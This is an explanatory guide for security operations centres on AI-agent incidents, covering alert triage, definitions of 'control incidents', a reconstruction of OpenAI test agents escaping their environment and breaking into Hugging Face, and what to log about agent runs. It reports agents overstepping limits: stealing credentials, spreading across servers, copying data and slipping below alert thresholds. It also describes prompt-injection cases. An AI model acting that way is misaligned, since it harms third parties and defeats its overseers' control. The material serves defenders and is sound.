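# Preparing a security operations centre for incidents involving frontier AI systems: telemetry, playbooks and case context

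## What does a security operations centre do, and what changes when an AI system is involved?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the in-house or contracted team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, triages the alerts they produce and runs the first response to incidents. The team works from telemetry, the records that systems emit about what they did, when, and under which identity. Companies now connect frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to their mail, files and business software, so a SOC must monitor these systems too. Attackers may target an AI system or use one, and an AI system may also do damage without anyone instructing it to.

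A SOC can miss an intrusion. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described two exercises in which its staff simulated intrusions at organisations that had requested them. At the first organisation, the testers breached several workstations, raised their privileges and moved to other systems without the SOC ever flagging them (Bennet, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, 2026). The second organisation's SOC caught and isolated the testers' first attempt.

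### One alert, from log to playbook

Suppose that at 03:12 someone uses an accounts clerk's user name to sign in to the company's email from a country where the company has no staff. The identity provider, the service that checks passwords and issues sign-in sessions, logs the time, account, network address, device and result. Eleven minutes later the mail service logs a new rule that forwards the clerk's incoming mail to an outside address, though neither log entry means much on its own.

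Both entries go to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs from many sources and lets analysts search and correlate them. The SIEM first has to put the entries into a common form. One source may label a network address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). Clocks in different time zones cause a similar problem. The SIEM then compares the entries with a baseline of normal activity and with the security team's rules. The entries match a rule for an unusual sign-in followed by a new forwarding rule, so the SIEM raises an alert.

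An analyst now triages the alert, judging whether it is real and how urgent it is. The standard terms for this step come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. A cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or one that violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Imminent threats of either kind also count as incidents. The 03:12 sign-in is an event, and the analyst has to find out whether it belongs to an incident. Rules that fire too often make this harder,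 because analysts who see mostly false alarms start to miss the real ones.

The analyst telephones the clerk, who is at home and did not sign in, which confirms that someone else used the account. The analyst opens a case, the SOC's working file on one incident, which holds the alerts, evidence, decisions and timeline. The response then follows a playbook, a written procedure for one type of incident, with triggers, steps, decision points and owners. For a compromised account, the steps might be to end the open sessions, reset the password, delete the forwarding rule and work out which messages left the company. If those messages held personal data, the legal team joins the response.

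To learn what else the intruder did, the analyst searches other logs:

- Endpoint logs come from laptops and servers and show which programs ran, which files they changed and which network connections they opened.
- Identity logs show who signed in, from where and by what method, and which permissions or access tokens the account received.
- Cloud logs show changes to rented infrastructure, such as a new virtual machine or a storage area that someone opened to the public.
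- SaaS logs come from applications that a vendor hosts ("software as a service"), such as mail and file sharing, and show actions inside them, for example a new sharing link.
- API logs show requests from one program to another through an application programming interface: which key made the request, what it asked for and whether it succeeded.
- Data logs show who read, queried, exported or downloaded particular files and database tables.

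Gaps in log collection can hide activity from a security operations centre. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an organisation that forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory servers and cannot see what happens on the other two. Data from a connected source can also be inadequate for an investigation. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* lists the usual reasons: the data arrives late, lacks key details, has unreliable timestamps, or survives only as a summary.

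### What an AI agent consists of

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text; it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context (all the input the model receives at a given step), runs its tool calls and enforces the limits set on it.

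A tool call is a model's request to run a command, query an API, read a file or send a message. The harness carries out the request, normally under a non-human identity (an account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person). The trajectory is the ordered record of one run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results.

Some of the text in a model's context comes from neither its user nor its operator. In retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents and inserts relevant passages into the context. Memory is text that the harness saves from one run and supplies in a later one, such as a note that a supplier has changed its bank details. An investigator who looks only at the user's request will therefore miss part of the context.

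Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because language models do not separate instructions from other data. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, distinguishes two forms in a report covered by Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). In the direct form the attacker addresses the model, and in the indirect form the attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that the model reads later. Training reduces the problem, but the Center does not consider it sufficient protection. Injected text can also persist after the run in which the model first read it. In a demonstration called Morris II, a malicious email entered the database from which an email assistant retrieved material, and the assistant then wrote new emails containing the same malicious text along with sensitive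 information.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an invoice agent that reads suppliers' emails, checks their bills and can search and share documents in the company's file store. One morning it reads a supplier email that contains instructions hidden from human readers. The agent searches the file store, finds a confidential file and shares it with an address outside the company.

### Four roles an AI system can have

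The label "AI incident" is too vague for a case like this. Organisations have no shared definition of the term, according to the Gartner analyst Craig Porter, whose talk is covered in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. In *AI Incident Management*, NIST staff Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose separating incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from those in which it is the subject, through misuse or malfunction. A SOC also needs to separate misuse from malfunction, because only misuse involves a human adversary. Gerard Johansen made that distinction in a 2026 webcast for Antisyphon Training, with separate classes for attackers' use of AI, attacks on AI and incidents that arise internally. For investigators, it helps to add a fourth role, the AI system as a holder of evidence.

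When the AI system is the target, the attacker compromises the system itself. Raunak and Cihon's examples include prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning.

When an AI system is the attacker's instrument, it may belong to neither the victim nor anyone the victim deals with. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that attackers use AI to automate every stage of an intrusion. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that attackers probed Siemens industrial controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The victim's SOC may see only the scripts' traffic and never learn that a model wrote them.

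An AI system can also cause harm that nobody told it to cause, as when agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs that month, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure how often commercial agents misbehave. Porter predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from oversharing, unacceptable use or misguided AI behaviour inside the organisation, rather than from malicious attacks. His forecast combines employees' mistakes with those of the models.

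Finally, an AI system may simply hold evidence. If an employee pasted a customer list into a chat assistant before leaving for a competitor, the assistant worked normally, but its chat history shows what the employee pasted and when.

An AI system can have several roles in one incident. The invoice agent is first a target and then an instrument, and its trajectory contains the email text that explains both roles.

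### Control incidents and near-misses

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) now gives the third role an official definition. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. US agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The full terms are therefore "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss".

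A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Harm to an outside party is not required. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

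Under a footnote, actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The invoice case is therefore a cybersecurity incident, because the agent followed an attacker's instruction. If there had been no hidden text, and the agent had shared the same file with the same recipient because that seemed a quick way to settle a disputed bill, it would be a control incident, provided the action counted as significant. If the file store had blocked that attempt, "near-miss" would probably fit. The wording is awkward in at least one case, where an honest supplier openly asks for the file and the agent shares it. The supplier is neither the operator nor an adversary, so on a literal reading the agent has acted uninstructed.

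The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to. A control incident can also fall outside cybersecurity, for example when an agent moves machinery or makes a payment without authorisation.

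There is a case for a new term. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The older definition covers violations of security and acceptable use policies, so an agent that breaks a written rule arguably falls under it already. But all seven of Nelson and colleagues' examples involve an attacker, and many limits on an agent's task are not written in any policy. NIST plans to revise the guide, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible split into one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

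The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga criticises the new definition in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calling its exclusion of injected actions a blind spot. That seems only partly right, since an injected agent that leaks a file still falls under the older definition. The stronger complaint is that the guidance is written for the laboratories that run agents and contains little for the companies whose systems those agents reach.

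### Why the first alert does not settle the cause

The SOC will probably first learn of the invoice case from a single log entry from the file store, which records that the invoice agent's account shared a confidential file with an outside address. At least four sequences of events could have produced that entry.

| What happened | Role of the AI system | Control incident? | Evidence that would point to it |
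|---|---|---|---|
| An email carried hidden instructions | Target, then instrument | No, the action counts as instructed | The email's full text as the agent received it |
| The agent chose to share the file to settle a bill | Source of uninstructed harm | Yes, if significant and outside the operator's limits | A complete trajectory in which no input asks for the share |
| An intruder stole the agent's access key | Holder of evidence | No | A share in the file store's log with no matching tool call |
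| An employee told the agent to share the file | Instrument, if the employee meant harm | No, if the employee spoke for the operator | The employee's request and the employee's own permissions |

In Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a specialist at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, objects that an agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident happens, and that the investigator has only an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. BeyondTrust has an interest in putting identity first, but the point holds for every row of the table. The label may also matter outside the SOC. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, which is a reason not to write "control incident" in a case file on the first morning.

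The clerk's case was easier because the activity looked like an intrusion. The invoice agent uses its own valid credentials, from its usual location, to do something its account may do. But an account can have permission to use a tool even when the task does not authorise every use of it. In Eurasia Review's example, a purchasing agent may compare offers but may not place an order. The identity system holds the account's permissions, but the limits of the task may be recorded only in the agent's instructions, or known only to the person who set it up. Network controls can also miss unauthorised use. In one demonstration that the Center for Internet Security cites, a coding assistant followed instructions hidden in a documentation page and sent code and access-key data to an outside address that its default settings allowed.

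The cause may also be text, such as a hidden paragraph in an email, which contains no malware and doesn't produce the strange sign-in that a stolen password would. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that conventional network, endpoint and identity monitoring may not capture prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that an organisation that cannot establish how far an AI incident reaches may end up suspending far more than it needs to. An analyst can settle some questions by phoning an employee, but asking an agent is less reliable. It will produce an explanation on request, which Mitiga's executive advises treating as a claim and not as evidence.

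Rerunning the agent on the same email is a weak test. Models commonly pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions, and the agent's memory, the retrieved documents or the model version may have changed since the original run. If an agent obeys a particular hidden instruction one time in ten, there is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five independent reruns will all come out clean. Clean reruns therefore don't rule out the email as the cause of the leak, though a rerun that reproduces the leak shows that the email could have caused it. The analyst has to rely on the records of the original run to establish what happened that morning.

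## What happened when AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents were inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. They took credentials and moved from one group of servers to another. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team stopped the agents without knowing whose they were, and learned a week later that they were OpenAI's.

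In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. According to OpenAI's first statement (2026), the agents then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and went looking for them.

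### From the first activity to the last

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, on 27 July. The earliest action in it took place at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's network. That day they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as their base for the rest of the intrusion.

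Friday was quieter. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article by the IT firm noze, reports 1,135 actions that day, mostly reconnaissance. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

On Saturday 11 July the agents used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's dataset-processing software reveal secrets and then run their code. The rest of the evening went quickly:

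- At 17:24 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server.
- By 19:53 the agents had full control of one machine and were spreading across eleven.
- At 21:23 they joined a compromised machine to the company's private network with a key they had found on the way.
- At 22:43 a stolen credential gave them administrator rights on several internal clusters (groups of servers that run software under common management).

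The first of the four times comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the other three come from noze. The credential used at 22:43 belonged to a shared account that had administrator rights only because of a configuration error. OpenAI's technical report describes a somewhat narrower result, with administrator-level access to one cluster and control of a host machine in another.

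On Sunday the agents used their stolen credentials on the internal network and in the systems that hold source code. On Monday 13 July they copied data out, tried to secure their access and cleaned up. The last recovered action dates from 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team had cut network access. By OpenAI's later count, the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

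On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end. The company said it did not know which model the system used.

### What the security team saw and missed

Hugging Face's defences produced signals from early on, blocking numerous malicious requests over several days, but nobody reacted. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* attributes this to the way SIEM systems often class blocked attempts as purely informational.

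Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, writes that the reconnaissance consisted of low-confidence probes that individually fell below the thresholds for escalation. According to a second SANS page, based on Hugging Face's debrief to security leaders, the probing also blended into legitimate automation. This is plausible because Hugging Face's servers process strangers' datasets all day, which produces many automated requests and errors.

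Several security tools raised alerts during the attack, including the SIEM and the software that monitors running programs. It was a weekend, and the alerts' severity was too low to page anyone.

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security telemetry, and eventually detected the intrusion by correlating signals. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, however, the defenders lacked correlation while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the signals were correlated late, or were correlated without raising the severity. Hugging Face's post of 16 July dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. One of the fixes listed in the post is that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

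The delay mattered because the agents spread quickly. About 45 hours passed between the first command on Saturday and the last recovered action on Monday. If an alert had reached a person within an hour of the first command, the team would have had more than four hours before the agents gained administrator rights on other clusters. Even so, one responder might not have been able to understand the problem and cut the access in that time.

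Most of the agents' actions failed, and the technical timeline describes a successful path hidden among thousands of failed ones. Raising the severity of every blocked probe would have overwhelmed the responders with alerts. A SOC's alert rules have to base severity on the pattern of activity.

Decoys might also have helped. These are fake credentials or systems that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any use of them is suspicious. Hugging Face's team said in the debrief that it should have had some in place. SANS claims that an agent issuing thousands of commands would trip one within the first hour. That is plausible for agents that tried every credential they found, but nobody has tested the claim on this intrusion.

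When responders looked closely, they could tell that they were not dealing with a person. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the industry association published on 27 July, the agents repeated steps that had already worked, followed sophisticated attacks with malformed or pointless commands, and filled activity logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of The Register's coverage, adds that the agents left encryption keys behind. Responders can use these signs to identify an agent, but not to determine who runs it or whether anyone gave it instructions.

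### Containment: new credentials and rebuilt servers

Hugging Face's team closed the flaws in dataset processing, removed the agents' foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. According to SANS, the team eventually replaced every credential.

The team had good reason to go that far, because the agents had collected credentials for the private network, several cloud environments, the code repositories and the company's messaging platform. They had also obtained a signing key, which let them create valid new tokens. Revoking stolen tokens does not lock out an intruder who can make more, so the team also had to replace the key. A quick search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic, so the team could not rely on such a search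 to list what the agents had taken.

The team also rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies of systems known to be good. That figure is rough, and it's unclear whether it refers to machines, clusters or services. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the servers. Responders could not reliably tell this code from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine, so they rebuilt wherever they had doubts. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now recommends that others also restore from known-good images rather than try to reconstruct steps that an agent may have invented. This advice suits companies that can recreate their servers automatically, but for others a rebuild on this scale could take longer than the investigation it is meant to replace.

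Rebuilding systems destroys evidence unless responders copy it first. Hugging Face still reconstructed the attack, with help from an AI model it ran on its own hardware after commercial models refused its requests.

The damage to customers was small for an intrusion of this depth. According to the technical timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The Cloud Security Alliance's document, published the same day, mentions three partial datasets. Hugging Face checked its published software and found that it matched the expected fingerprints. Its review found no unauthorised changes to source code, although OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository and proposed a change to it. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted without a merge, so a check of the remaining code could have found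 no changes.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

For a week after containment, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier observes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the intrusion would have been an international crisis (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). On 16 July, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that the model came from a Chinese company.

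OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a conference talk by OpenAI, gives the date as 16 July. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related API calls. These came from later activity on OpenAI's own network, and at first nothing connected them with Hugging Face.

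OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they found the connection only when they compared it after a routine request to replace credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident. The same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July.

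OpenAI's responders had received earlier warnings:

- In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a sweep of network ports. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage of the same service, responders found an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline and fixed the known flaw, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

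OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. Jake Williams, a faculty member at the research firm IANS, calls the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence" in the firm's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

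The June decision is the most instructive for a SOC. A port sweep during a hacking test looks like a normal part of the test, just as the probes at Hugging Face looked like ordinary automation. To judge the alert, the on-call staff needed to know which systems were in scope for the test.

Under the definitions that US agencies published in October, the July events would be a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident for OpenAI. Hugging Face's responders could not make that distinction during the attack, and they did not need it to cut the agents off.

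### What the published figures measure

The public accounts give several sizes and durations for the intrusion. Most of them fit together once it is clear what each one covers.

| Figure | Given by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 17,000 events | Hugging Face, 16 July | Entries in the agents' action log at the time of the first analysis |
| About 17,600 actions | The technical timeline, 27 July | All recovered actions, including failures and steps outside Hugging Face's network |
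| About 6,280 clusters | The technical timeline | Groups into which analysts sorted those actions, not clusters of servers |
| About 20,000 commands | SANS | An approximate figure reported by Hugging Face |
| About four and a half days | noze | Time from the first recovered action anywhere to the last |
| About two and a half days | The technical timeline | Time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure |
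| Under 13 hours | OpenAI | Time from running code on one server to high-level access on several clusters |

The best count is 17,600 actions, which includes only those Hugging Face recovered. Because it counts actions rather than alerts, it doesn't measure the workload a SOC's analysts would have seen on screen. The actions were also unevenly spread, with 7,677 of them (44%) falling on Saturday 11 July.

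The Cloud Security Alliance describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet third day and an intense fourth, but in Hugging Face's daily counts the second day is quiet and the third is the busiest. The daily counts deserve more trust because the Alliance drew on a call with the response team on 23 July, four days before Hugging Face published its reconstruction. Reuters reported that the attack started on 11 July, which matches the entry into Hugging Face rather than the first activity elsewhere.

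SANS also includes a claim that AI attacks run about 47 times faster than human ones. That number comes from other research, and nobody measured it in this incident.

### How far the case applies to other organisations

Hugging Face is an AI company, and its responders had resources that most SOCs lack. They already used a language model to triage alerts, and they could set up another on their own hardware during the emergency. They were also lucky to retrieve some of the agents' own logs from the base on Modal while fighting the intrusion. The count of 17,600 actions is based on those logs, whereas most victims would have only the records of their own systems. The case therefore doesn't show how long an ordinary company would take to detect or understand such an attack, though a company with fewer specialists would probably be slower.

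Hugging Face was an unusually attractive and exposed target. It held the answers the agents wanted, and its business requires it to process files from anyone who uploads them. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. So an accounting firm can't use this incident to estimate its own chance of encountering such agents.

The weaknesses were common. The technical timeline lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among them, and says that a capable human attacker could have exploited the same flaws. Companies outside AI also get low-severity alerts at weekends, and the human testers in CISA's exercise went unnoticed too.

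Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The two companies' accounts agree on the main dates and on the stolen credentials, which makes them somewhat more credible because the companies began their investigations separately. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem draws on more than 50 security leaders, and nearly 700 attended the call behind it. However, they heard about only one intrusion, a month before OpenAI published its technical report. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it.

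The post-mortem recommends detection that correlates activity across agents, identities and systems instead of judging alerts one at a time. Hugging Face already had a form of this, but still lost a weekend of response time because no alert was severe enough to page anyone.

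## What should be recorded about an AI system's actions?

Hugging Face's responders could count 17,600 actions because they managed to retrieve some of the agents' own logs during the intrusion. A company that runs its own agents can decide in advance what the harness records, so it doesn't have to depend on recovering logs during an incident.

Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advises operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal steps, not only its inputs and outputs. The agencies also warn that these logs grow very large and are often repetitive, which makes useful entries hard to find. A SOC therefore needs to know what each record would help investigators establish.

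### What the model received

The user request shows who started a run and what they asked for. The harness should store its full text with the identity the person used to sign in, since a name typed into a message doesn't prove who sent it. Some agents run without a user request. The invoice agent, for example, starts when a supplier's email arrives, so its log should record the mailbox, the message and the rule that triggered the run.

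System instructions are the operator's standing directions to the model, including details such as the agent's purpose and what it is not allowed to do. An analyst needs them to judge whether the agent exceeded its limits. Teams edit these instructions often, so the record of each run should identify the stored version it used. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) calls it essential to be able to retrieve the system instructions, the user's prompts, any other parameters and the raw response, because a rerun may not reproduce that response.

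The harness should keep each retrieved passage exactly as the model received it, along with the source document, its author or sender, and the time of retrieval. A link to the source is a poor substitute because the owner of a web page can change it after the run, and an email program may not display the hidden paragraph that the invoice agent read. Knowing the origin also helps the analyst find other agents that read the same email.

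Memory records show when a false statement entered the system and in which later runs the agent read it. Suppose the invoice agent reads an email in March falsely stating that a supplier has new bank details, saves a note, and pays the wrong account in May. The record of the May run shows only that the agent read its own note. To trace the payment back to the email, the analyst needs the March memory record, with the saved text, the run in which it was saved and the input the agent had read in that run.

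### Which model ran, and with what settings

Recording the model's name and version lets an analyst check whether a change in behaviour coincided with a change of model. The harness should log both the model requested and the model that produced the response. These can differ, for example when a general name such as "latest" starts to point to a new version, or when a gateway forwards the request to another model.

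Configuration covers the run's other settings: the harness version, the available tools, the account's permissions, any limits on steps or spending, and the policies in force. These settings show what the agent could have done. Tool descriptions belong here too, because a model chooses its tools partly by reading them, and the Australian-led guidance warns that misleading descriptions can distort that choice. Because these descriptions are long and rarely change, the harness can store each version once and put only its fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, in each run's log.

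### What the agent did, and what stopped it

Tool calls show what the agent tried to do and what it learned. The tool's name alone is not very informative, since the invoice agent may share documents every working day. The arguments, which are the inputs the model supplies to the tool, show which file it shared and with whom. The result shows whether the call succeeded and what text came back, which can include hidden instructions that affect the agent's next step.

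The log should include refused and blocked actions, because they show whether the agent made failed attempts before it succeeded and are the main evidence for a near-miss. The model may decline a request, the harness may block a tool call, or the receiving system may deny it, so each entry should name the component that refused and the rule it applied.

An approval record shows whether a person authorised the action. It should contain the approver's identity, the time, the exact arguments and the text on the approver's screen, because the approver may have seen only a summary, such as "send pricing document to supplier", without the recipient's address. Comparing the approved arguments with the executed ones shows whether anything changed after approval.

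A guardrail is a separate check, such as a rule or a second model, that examines an input, an output or a proposed action. Its verdicts show whether the check ran, what the result was and which policy applied, so the harness should log passes as well as blocks. If a file leaks and the logged verdict is "allow", the guardrail ran and missed the leak. If there is no verdict, the guardrail may never have run, which would need a different fix.

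When an agent hands work to another agent, the log should link the two runs and record the instruction passed on and the identity under which the second agent worked. Otherwise the second run appears to have no origin. The Australian-led guidance gives the example of several agents that jointly approve payments, where fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent's decision caused a wrong payment.

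The harness should log errors because they can explain why an agent changed its behaviour. After a timeout, the agent may have switched from its usual tool to another. If the context grew too long, the harness may have dropped an instruction that forbade an action the agent then took. The harness should also record when logging fails, so that an analyst can distinguish a period of no activity from one with missing logs.

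The Coalition for Secure AI's list of essential attributes covers much of this, including identity, prompts, responses, model version, retrieved documents, tool calls and a session identifier. It has no field for approvals or memory writes. It includes a confidence score and measures of drift (gradual change in a system's inputs or outputs), which will usually help an engineering team more than an analyst investigating one leaked file.

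### One tool call, field by field

Two open standards offer common names for these records. OpenTelemetry is a widely used framework for emitting telemetry from applications. It describes each operation as a span, with a start and an end, and links the spans of one run into a trace. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events from different products.

The table shows a hypothetical log entry for when the invoice agent shared the file. The OpenTelemetry names come from *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* as it stood in April 2026.

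| Field | Value in the invoice case | OpenTelemetry | OCSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 17 November 2026, 09:14:07.412 to 09:14:07.958 UTC | Start and end of the span | `time`, `end_time` |
| Run and step | Run 5521, step 9 | Trace and parent span | `metadata.correlation_uid` |
| Sequence number | 118 | Custom field | `metadata.sequence` |
| Agent | invoice-agent, version 3.2 | Separate span for the agent | `actor.user` |
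| Account and credential | svc-invoice, key ending in 4c1f | No field on the tool span | General identity fields |
| Trigger and owner | Email 30418; accounts payable | No field on the tool span | No AI-specific field |
| Model | Name requested and name that answered | Separate span for the model call | `ai_model` |
| Tool | share_document | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `api.operation` |
| Call identifier | call-7f21 | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `api.request` |
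| Arguments | File 2207, "Supplier pricing 2027"; recipient r.holm@billing-help.example; read access; no expiry | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, opt-in | `api.request` |
| Text read before the call | Email 30418 at step 2; search results at step 8 | Model-call span, opt-in | No AI-specific field |
| Guardrail verdict | External-sharing policy, version 5: allow, low severity | No field on the tool span | No AI-specific field |
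| Approval | Not required under that policy | No field on the tool span | No AI-specific field |
| Result | Success; sharing link 88412; file store request 90377 | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, opt-in | `api.response` |
| Error | None | `error.type` | `status` |

The entry shows that the agent read the email before it shared the file, but it doesn't prove that the email caused the share. The analyst has to read the email to determine that. The analyst can use the file store's request number to check that the share took place.

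### What the two standards lack

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out system instructions, prompts, responses, and tool arguments and results, because this text is often large and sensitive. An unmodified installation would record that the invoice agent ran its sharing tool for about half a second at 09:14, but not the file, the recipient or the email.

A team can record the content in the telemetry itself, or store it separately and keep a reference in the telemetry. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, since the operator can then control access to the content separately. This suits a SOC because every analyst can search the telemetry, while only those working on a case can open the content.

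Sampling can also remove evidence. Engineering teams often keep only some of their traces to save money, which does little harm when they want to measure speed. But a team that keeps one trace in ten at random has a 90% chance of discarding the trace of the one run that leaked a file.

Some gaps remain even when content capture is switched on. The standard result field applies only to successful calls, so the record of a failed call may be just a short error class such as `timeout`. For a retrieved document, only an identifier and a relevance score are required, so the record may lack the text and the sender. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) lists three further omissions: whether the person behind the agent had authority over the data, whether the data was sensitive, and whether the action complied with policy. Kovrr sells software that fills these gaps, but it is right about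 authority, because the tool span has no field for that person or for the credential the agent used.

Telemetry can include a guardrail's verdict. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points to a standard event that can carry the result of a separate evaluator. Microsoft's own distribution of OpenTelemetry goes further. Its *Interface GuardrailFinding* defines fields for the policy, its version and its decision, and for the category, score and severity of the risk. Each verdict is placed under the model call or tool call that the guardrail protects, so an analyst can see which action it concerned.

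The field names are unstable. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and by 21 August they were still in development with no official release, according to Wang. An earlier version replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). A saved search for the old name would find nothing in the new data. Kovrr sensibly suggests translating incoming names into an internal set, so that a renamed field requires one new mapping rather than a new version of every detection rule.

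A naming standard also doesn't help with software that emits no telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that adding telemetry to each new AI framework takes engineers a lot of time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

OCSF has less that is specific to AI. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added an AI profile, which is an optional group of fields for ordinary security events. Schema documentation from the security data company Tenzir lists only two attributes in the profile. One describes the model, and the other describes the exchange (its protocol, roles, client and session). Neither is an obvious place to record an approval, a memory write or the origin of a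 retrieved passage.

An example from OWASP, a software security non-profit, records an agent's tool call as an ordinary OCSF API activity event. It puts the agent in the user field and sets the user type to 99, OCSF's code for "other". A SIEM can search for that, but the employee the agent acted for must then go in another field, and each company may choose a different one.

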